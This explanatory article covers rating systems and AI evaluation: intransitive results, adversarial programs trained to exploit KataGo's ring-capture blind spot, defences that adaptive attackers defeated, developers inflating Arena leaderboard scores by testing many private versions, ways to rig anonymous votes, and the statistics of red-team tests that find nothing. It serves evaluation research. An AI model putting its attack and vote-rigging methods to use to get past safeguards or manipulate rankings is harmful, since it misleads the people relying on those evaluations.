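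o3-mini was therefore a good choice of baseline for Arena-Hard with that group of models, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that the best baseline becomes a stronger model as the models under test improve. They advise testers to compare every pair when there are only two or three models, to avoid using the strongest or weakest model as a baseline, and to publish the share of informative prompts with the results.

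### What the discount assumes

Even with well-chosen pairings, the adjustment for weak opponents assumes that one number can describe a player's strength against everyone. Tang and colleagues tested this on eight sets of real contests, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. In all eight, extra information about the players improved predictions based on the rating difference, which it should not do if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The model can fail because of intransitivity, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It can also fail when the players have a clear order but the curve that converts rating differences into win probabilities is wrong, as in Sonas's chess games.

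Elo still predicted results better than more flexible systems in most of the eight sets, because those systems need far more games per player. That is a good reason to keep using it for prediction. But Tang and colleagues warn that uneven pairings can make Elo rank players in the wrong order even when a true order exists. This risk is especially high for a player who meets mostly weak opponents, because that player's rating depends on the part of the curve where small errors matter most.

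The pairings must also connect the whole pool, and the players must stay the same. A developer who updates a model without changing its name combines two players' results in one rating. The judge must stay the same too. Arena-Hard v2.0's software uses GPT-4.1 as its judge by default, whereas the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5, so their scores are not interchangeable. To decide whether a failed computer command was an AI agent's fault, Arena used a set of rules until October 2026, when it switched to a language model because the rules had sometimes flagged correct tests as failures. With human judges, the mix of voters can change, and a few people may cast many of the votes. CoArena therefore calculates its margins of error by voter, and publishes none when there are too few voters.

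When these assumptions hold, a rating measures relative strength within that pool, with that judge and mix of tasks. A lead of 100 points means the judge should prefer the stronger player about 64 times in 100. The level is arbitrary, and the average is 1500 in *DiagnosticIQ* and 1000 in CoArena. CoArena also counts a vote as a tie when the voter finds both results unacceptable, so two agents that fail every task will be rated equal, as they would if voters found them equally good.

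## When strength against one opponent does not carry over to another

A single number cannot describe strength in rock-paper-scissors, and contests between AI systems sometimes have the same structure. Suppose three programs play one another many times, and each row of a table shows how often one program beats each of the other two.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 99% | 1% |
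| B wins | 1% | – | 99% |
| C wins | 99% | 1% | – |

The results are intransitive because the wins form a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses a matrix like this one to show where Elo ratings fail. Each program wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, say 1500. The ratings then predict an even contest in every pairing, although each result is almost certain.

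### How copies of a player distort the ratings

The ratings also depend on how many programs of each kind take part. If somebody enters extra copies of C under other names, and every program plays every other equally often, A faces more opponents that beat it and B faces more that it beats.

| Copies of C | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of each C | Predicted chance that A beats B | Actual chance |
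|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 1410 | 1590 | 1500 | 26% | 99% |
| 10 | 1132 | 1868 | 1500 | 1.4% | 99% |

With ten copies of C, the ratings make B the overwhelming favourite against a program that almost always beats it, even though none of the programs has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that entering many copies of an opponent can inflate the rating of a program that beats it.

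If strength were fully transitive, the copies would do no harm, because the extra results would only match what the existing ratings predicted. So the ratings prevent players from climbing by beating weak opponents only to the extent that the pool has no cycles.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues give a way to measure how far that is. First convert every win rate into the rating gap it implies, so that 99 per cent becomes 798 points and 1 per cent becomes −798. Then average each player's gaps over the whole pool, counting zero for the player against itself. These averages serve as ratings, and are close to Bradley-Terry ratings when the contests are not too lopsided. The differences between them form the transitive part of the results, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. One rating per player can reproduce all the results exactly only if, for every three players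 i, j and k,

gap(i over j) + gap(j over k) + gap(k over i) = 0

In the first table, the sum is 3 × 798, or 2,394 points, and every average is zero. The results are entirely cyclic.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle in published results from computer Go. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version 70 per cent of the time. The second version won essentially all its games against a rival program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60 per cent of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each player two extra numbers, u and v, and added u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j to the rating difference between players i and j. This predicted the right favourite every time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone can still manipulate these extended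 ratings by adding copies of a player.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues use Nash averaging to deal with copies. In this method, two imaginary managers each choose a mixture of programs, such as "A half the time and B half the time", without seeing the other's choice. Each tries to maximize the expected advantage, in rating points, of a program drawn from their own mixture over one drawn from the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures where neither manager could gain by changing only their own. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across programs. A program's score is its average advantage over the equilibrium mixture.

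With one copy each of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each program a third of the weight, and all three score zero. If a second C enters, the two copies share C's third and every score is still zero. When the programs have a clear order, the best one gets all the weight, so the others are scored on their results against it. A program that everyone beats gets no weight, so beating it adds nothing to a score, however many copies enter.

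The same calculation can discount easy tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, one of them human, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first. They suggest programs had seemed better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

Nash averaging has its own drawbacks. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three players start in a rock-paper-scissors cycle that gradually gives way to a clear order. They stay tied until the order reaches a certain strength, and then one suddenly drops about 260 points. A small error in the data could therefore change a ranking a great deal. The results also depend on who takes part, because the method cannot give weight to an opponent that nobody entered.

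*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) tests a related method on language models, using preferences drawn from three judges, each with a consistent ranking. Cycles can still appear when such judges vote together. If one ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The new method recovered the true comparison more accurately than Bradley-Terry. But the researchers chose a mixture of judges that could produce cycles, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are among real voters.

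### Cycles may be rarer among strong players

Cycles would be a smaller problem for rankings of the best systems if they mostly involved mediocre players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that this tends to be true of games people enjoy. Players need to feel that practice makes them better, so skill must count for a lot. They also need a choice of styles, and some styles beat others without being better overall. As players improve, they learn to handle every style, and skill decides more of the games. The worst players lose to everybody in much the same way. If height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles, the result looks like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

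Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this. In a long game, two programs can use their early moves as a code to identify each other, then look up in a table which of them should win and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins, so a cycle can be as long as the code allows. Czarnecki and colleagues show that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Programs that lose on purpose to some opponents are of middling strength at best, so these cycles are in the wide part of the top.

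The narrowing above middling skill is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by simulation. For each of several games, they generated about 1,000 players by varying how far a standard search program looked ahead, and added some that tried to lose. They then found the Nash equilibrium mixture, removed the group of players in it, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group at one level of skill means that many players at that level beat one another in cycles. In the real games, the groups were largest at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

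If the hypothesis is right, a single rating should work fairly well for strong players who have mostly played one another, but less well for players rated on games against a middling opponent, because that opponent's style will affect the results more.

### A chess model that beat two higher-rated rivals

Results against a single mid-strength opponent can be misleading, as an October 2026 study shows. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) presents a family of chess models that choose moves without searching ahead. Badanin rated these models and their rivals by having each play Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, with its strength limited to a rating of 2000. At that setting, Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes.

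The model CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE scored about 35 per cent against Stockfish, which gave it a rating of 1890. ChessLFM (using a short search) and Otter did better against Stockfish, with ratings of 2001 and 2021. On those ratings, PLAYER-BASE should have scored about 35 per cent against ChessLFM and 32 per cent against Otter, but in matches of 1,000 games it scored 57.5 and 56.1 per cent. The standard error of such a score is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

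PLAYER-BASE, Otter and the weakened Stockfish form a cycle, and the split into transitive and cyclic parts shows its size in rating points.

| Pairing | Gap from their games | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAYER-BASE over Otter | +43 | −15 | +58 |
| Otter over Stockfish | +21 | −37 | +58 |
| Stockfish over PLAYER-BASE | +110 | +52 | +58 |

In every pairing the cyclic part is larger than the transitive part. Otter's lead over Stockfish is close to the margin of error, but the three gaps would add up to well over 100 points even if the two were equal.

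Badanin then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 64,746 games, from 72 pairings of 20 players, with Stockfish fixed at 2000. The three CHSM8 models in the comparison rose by about 115 points. PLAYER-BASE rose to 2006, ahead of Otter at 1972 and ChessLFM at 1969, so the ranking now matched the head-to-head results. But the new ratings also put PLAYER-BASE level with Stockfish, which had taken about two thirds of the points in their games. Badanin acknowledges that a single rating per model cannot capture the remaining intransitivity. The published margins of error are therefore too narrow, and Badanin considers the order more reliable than the numbers.

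Even the order of the ranking depends on which models are in the pool. With only PLAYER-BASE, Otter and Stockfish, Otter would finish about 15 points ahead of PLAYER-BASE, but in the full fit it is 34 points behind. This is probably partly because the rivals never played one another. Most of them played about 1,000 games against Stockfish and 3,000 against the three CHSM8 models, two of which are further-trained versions of the third. Closely related models in a pool can distort the ratings much as copies do.

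The seven highest-rated models kept their order in the new fit, as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. This is weak support, though, because the fit could not have detected a cycle among models that were never compared with each other.

### A Go program that amateurs beat and champions could not

Go is a much harder case for the hypothesis. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human professional. It learned by self-play, playing games against copies of itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

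Wang and colleagues could show KataGo's neural network any position and observe its output, but could not see its internal weights. The adversary started from random play and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, which stayed fixed. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

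The first adversary took only 0.13 per cent as much computing power to train as KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary exploited a deeper fault. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. Training this second adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

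KataGo's search before each move is measured in visits, and about 4,000 visits make it much stronger than the best human players. The second adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Its score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo implies a rating 623 points above KataGo's, but its games against amateurs imply a rating below theirs. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against Czarnecki and colleagues' hypothesis that contests involving very strong players are mostly transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues had sampled players produced by ordinary search programs, none of which was trained to exploit one particular opponent, so their hypothesis may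 still describe players who are trying to beat everyone.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

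### Defences that stopped only the old adversary

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

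In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

| Defence | Wins by an earlier adversary | Wins by an adversary trained against the defence |
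|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the new adversaries in the table won by capturing rings, using variations that would be no harder for a human to handle. Another adversary found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

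The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the tests, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the adversary with 65 per cent in the table won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. KataGo's developers also added the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network, the newest they tested.

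A tester who used only the earlier adversaries would have concluded that all three defences worked. (Attackers who adapt to a defence cause the same problem for the safeguards on language models.)

### Why self-play missed the fault

Self-play reveals little about faults that both copies share, even though evenly matched games carry the most information about relative strength. If both copies of a Go program misjudge rings of stones, neither will deliberately attack one. A win is then about equally likely whether or not the program has the fault, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and playing millions more games hardly helps.

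In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues show that self-play in practice can produce a strategy that is still easy to exploit. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of this weakness, since the vision transformer shared it and playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. Programs from other organisations, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had the same weakness, so cross-play (contests between different programs) would probably not have revealed it either.

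Training against a more varied set of opponents might work better. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations, players that trained against only a few others kept cycling through strategies, but those that trained against more than a certain number reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiters", players whose job was to find weaknesses in the others.

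However, training a variety of adversaries takes a lot of computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power and searches for diverse situations in which a program makes mistakes, without training an adversary.

### Does the fault matter in ordinary play?

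One could argue that these attacks are weak evidence about KataGo's normal strength. Wang and colleagues could query its network as often as they liked, attacked a version that never changed, and used a great deal of computing power. KataGo had been public since 2019, and they knew of nobody who had exploited these faults before.

A match in July 2026 supports this reply. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026) but won the second by playing cautiously and protecting his early lead (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points to take the match 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). If the best human player needs a head start to win narrowly, KataGo's high rating is a fair guide to how it will do against people who play normally.

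The point about access is weaker, because Wang and colleagues needed access to find the trick, but Pelrine needed only records of the adversary's games to use it. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo. An attacker could therefore learn a trick on an open program and try it on a closed one.

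Top players now know about such tricks. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. The player makes messy moves, which the program follows passively until it collapses. Ke said this works even when the program has a nine-stone head start, and he was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known it in 2017.

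## Who the opponents and judges are in public chatbot rankings

Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit KataGo, and nobody on Arena does this to a rival chatbot. A high rating is still good evidence about a model only if the platform chose suitable opponents and visitors voted for the right qualities. Critics have raised doubts about both.

### From a prompt to a rank

Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking of 22 November, based on 9,241,799 votes. Eighteen months earlier, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) gave a total of just over 3 million. Across all its services, Arena (2026) now counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The text ranking takes shape in five steps:

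1. A visitor enters a prompt and votes on two unnamed answers.
2. Arena discards votes that it considers unreliable. It keeps only some of the votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of the total. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model identify itself (under 4 per cent) and, since September 2025, votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.
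3. It gives rare pairings more weight and common ones less.
4. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the weighted votes, with extra terms for the style of the answers.
5. It calculates a confidence interval for each rating, and uses the intervals to work out how high or low each model could rank.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking, and usually has more by then. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

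These ranges matter because the top ratings are close together. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. With that gap, Carbon would be expected to score 51 per cent against Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. If every rating had a margin of 5 points either way, Fable 5.2 could rank anywhere from third to fifteenth or lower.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

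*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the ranking. It combines several sources covering about 2 million battles (Arena's word for paired comparisons) and 243 models from 42 developers, and focuses on January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models appear in the ranking.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. To identify the developers, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found 16 more from Meta in the separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so a few of these attributions may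 be wrong.

A developer with 27 scores can release the model with the highest one and keep the others private. Each score is the model's true rating plus some error, so the highest score is probably above that model's true rating. If N versions are identical and each score has a standard error s, the highest score exceeds the true rating by s × e(N) on average, where e(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution.

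| Versions tested | e(N) | Excess if s = 10 points | Excess if s = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

With about 1,200 votes against equal opponents, close to Arena's minimum, a model's score has a standard error of 10 points. In the November ranking, an extra 20 points would have moved a model from eighth place to second.

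Real versions differ, so the winner is usually better as well as luckier. If the true ratings also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores would be about 28 points above the average rating. Half of that would be luck and half would be a real improvement, though only in what Arena's voters like.

Llama 4 shows how much the model a developer enters in a ranking can differ from the one it releases. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform then added the public version of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked 260th in November 2026.

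Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's staff objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. They are right that this is noise, because the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a developer who publishes the higher score exploits that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that difference was probably real.

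The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues report simulations in which testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and, elsewhere in the same paper, testing 20 adds about 50. The first gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena replied that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate matches the table above if the standard error is 5 points. The simulations are therefore good evidence that selection inflates scores, but they don't reliably show by how much.

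LMArena also pointed out that the excess shrinks as new votes arrive. A model that gained 20 points by selection over its first 1,200 votes would keep about 7.5 of them after another 2,000 votes if the platform pooled all the votes, and none if it discarded the old ones. The excess is largest at launch, when a developer is most likely to advertise the score.

### Opponents that a model seldom or never meets

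A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles it takes part in. Singh and colleagues recorded rates of up to 34 per cent for models from Google and OpenAI, 22 per cent for xAI and 17.9 per cent for Meta, but only 3.3 per cent for Reka, a startup. Rare sampling widens a rating's margin of error, which makes luck more important, but it doesn't in itself push the rating up or down.

Sampling a model more often can raise its developer's later ratings, because the developer gets more data to train on. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt the platform sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December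 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the copy with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent, a gain of about 200 rating points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena objected that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and no human voters. That is a good reason not to expect a 200-point gain on the site, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style contests without scoring higher on a test of knowledge.

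Singh and colleagues also found that the platform had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

Removing an opponent can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because visitors' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. In one of the team's simulations, which had four models, model B beats model D 90 per cent of the time on one type of task and 20 per cent on another. With an even mix of tasks, B would win 55 per cent of the time, which implies a rating lead of 35 points. If D is removed while almost all the prompts are of the first type, B's rating still reflects a lead of about 382 points. Removing D halfway through the simulation left B and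 C rated too high and A and D too low.

Removals also weaken the links between old models and new ones. Suppose the only battles linking a group of old models to a group of new ones are ten between one old model and one new model of equal strength. Thousands of votes within each group would settle the order of its models, but the estimated gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 110 points. Without those ten battles, nobody could estimate the gap.

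Indirect comparisons also depend on the rule that odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A should beat C by 6 to 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the axiom behind this rule fails in Chatbot Arena when models are similar.

Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with known ratings and found that when pairings were sparse, the calculated ratings put the four weakest in the wrong order. They showed that removing models on this scale could split Arena's pool into separate parts, but not that it had. Arena still includes old battles against retired models when it calculates ratings, so some of the links between models survive.

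### What the platform changed

LMArena accepted some of the criticisms and has since changed several rules.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers test many private versions | Any developer may, under a policy it published in March 2024 | Still allowed, with no stated limit |
| Developers publish only the best score | The gain is small and fades, but some early scores will carry a "provisional" label | A "preliminary" label until the model has enough new votes |
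| The platform samples some models far more often | It shows the best models more often to improve the site for users | Usually equal chances, with adjustments, and more weight for rare pairings |
| The platform removes models silently | It will mark retired models clearly | A public list of retired models |

LMArena had promised to keep the label until a model collected 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label now applies to every anonymously tested model, but the rules no longer specify a number of votes. To get a score before the public can use a model elsewhere, its developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the entry if the released model is different, a rule that would have covered the Llama 4 case.

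The weighting of rare pairings, introduced in July 2025, makes uneven sampling less harmful. Arena's stronger claim, that its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates are, is true only if the model behind the ratings is correct and the pool is well connected, because weighting cannot supply votes for pairings that never took place. The weighting also widens the confidence intervals, as Arena acknowledges.

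LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagreed about how many battles involved open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena said the share was 40.9 per cent, not 8.8 per cent as the paper suggested. The paper's smaller figure covers only models whose developers publish the training code or data as well as the weights. Adding its 8.9 per cent for these models to the 29.7 per cent for open-weight ones gives 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

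Singh and colleagues still disagree with LMArena about who knew private testing was available. The researchers concluded from the absence of academic laboratories that the platform had told only certain developers. LMArena answered that the policy was public and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check either account because the platform leaves private battles out of the data it publishes.

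The most important recommendation was that Arena should publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased versions, and limit each developer to testing perhaps three such versions at a time. Arena has done neither. It gives the results of private tests to the developer and publishes a score only if the model becomes available to the public. Readers therefore don't know whether a developer tested one version of a new model, in which case the rating needs no correction, or 27, in which case they should subtract 20 points. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's income has reached an annual rate of $100 million and comes from selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

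### What voters reward

Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs". A false answer can seem to fit if the visitor doesn't know it is false. Suppose model X answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and model Y only 70 per cent. Their mistakes are unrelated, but Y writes more agreeably. Voters check the facts in 30 per cent of battles, and if they find that only one answer is right, they choose it. In all other cases they prefer Y 60 per cent of the time. Y then wins 56 per cent of the votes and is rated 42 points above X. Voters would have to check about three quarters of the battles for X to tie with Y.

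The platform's style correction deals with one kind of agreeable writing. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, bold phrases and list items. The corrected model is

log odds that A beats B = θA − θB + γ × (style of A − style of B)

where θ is a model's strength, as before, and γ is a set of weights, one per feature, that the computer estimates from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ for length will be positive and long-winded models will lose some of their rating. But the calculation needs models that vary their style. If a model always wrote at the same length, its own battles would give no indication of how it would do with shorter answers. *What Wins a Vote?* uses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, to distinguish the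 effect of style within one model's answers from differences between models.

Models that write more can still rank higher after ratings are corrected for style. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between the typical length of a model's answers and its human rating was 0.78 without style correction and 0.72 with it. These correlations are based on only ten models, and better models may write longer answers because they include more useful content.

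Arena has found other biases in its voters. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison between two models. Arena reports that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It now corrects for both. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes a ranking introduced in July 2026 in which programs trained on millions of past votes judge the answers instead of voters. These programs may learn the voters' biases along with their preferences.

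Visitors, who are not a cross-section of the public, also choose the questions. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Such questions do little to test how well a model knows medieval literature.

### What a draw means

In chess, a draw suggests that the players are about equally good, and chatbot rating systems treat draws the same way. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena battles, about 160,000 in total, of which 30 to 40 per cent were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Leaving the ratings unchanged after draws improved the predictions by 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system, even though the battles being predicted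 still included draws.

The reason seems to be that draws depend more on the question than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the most unequal tenth of pairings.

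A weak opponent can therefore draw on an easy question. Suppose a strong model wins 75 per cent of the votes that have a winner, which implies a lead of 191 points. If 35 per cent of all its battles are draws on easy questions, and each counts as half a win, its score falls to 66 per cent and its lead to 117 points. The order stays the same, but the ranking understates the gap. Votes from interrupted chats push the measured lead up instead, because Arena discards those without a winner.

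### Rigging the vote

A few dishonest voters can change a model's rank when the ratings are this close. For a model that wins about half its contests, extra wins equal to 2 per cent of its votes add about 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November. That would take about 25 votes for a new model with 1,200 votes, and about 400 for one with 20,000. At a sampling rate of 3.3 per cent, the attacker would also have to wait about 30 battles each time for the right model to appear.

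Hiding models' names does not stop people from voting for or against a particular model. Singh and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who showed that attackers can easily work out which model wrote an answer and vote accordingly. Min and colleagues (2025) also found ways to raise a model's rank by rigging votes. Singh and colleagues add that the platform tells developers when a test starts and which codename their model has, which could make cheating easier. The platform checks for bots, limits votes from each internet address, and filters out arbitrary voting and prompts that ask a model to identify itself. Those filters would be less likely to catch an attacker who recognises a model by its writing style and otherwise votes honestly.

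### Rank and accuracy

Evidence from 2026 suggests that human ratings predict accuracy on some tasks but not others. *RSI Arena* compared the ratings of its ten models with their benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.73 for benchmark progress overall, 0.77 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.95 for WildBench, where a language model rates chat answers much as a visitor would. For two mathematics competitions, it was only 0.10 and −0.30. With ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so the mathematics results are consistent with no relationship. *RSI Arena* suggests one possible reason: a model can solve more problems by reasoning for longer but lose votes as a result. One of the ten models used up its word limit on reasoning in 8.6 per cent of its answers and had to be asked again for a conclusion.

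*DR-Arena* (2026) compares Arena's ranking of AI systems that search the web with several tests of research ability. Its own automated test, which checks facts against live web pages, ranked six systems in almost the same order as the voters did. The rank correlation was 0.94, which is what swapping two adjacent systems would produce. Two tests with fixed questions correlated negatively with the voters' ranking, but with so few systems that could easily be chance.

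A model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to the accuracy of any one answer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model, GLM 5.2, to score a large sample of Arena answers for factual accuracy. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation was between answers from the same model. Checking an answer is therefore a much better way to learn whether it is true than looking up the rank of the model that wrote it.

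## What a red-team exercise that finds nothing can show

Testers judge a model's safety only by its answers to the prompts they thought of trying. If none of those answers is harmful, the model has beaten its testers, and the published record may contain little more than the number of prompts. Doctors face the same problem when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The number of patients or prompts is easier to establish than the thoroughness of the search.

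### The rule of three

Suppose every prompt has the same probability p of producing a failure, and the prompts are independent. The probability of a clean result on n prompts is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

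AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. A clean result on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test that Kaur reviewed, lowers the limit to 0.14 per cent, or 1 in 701.

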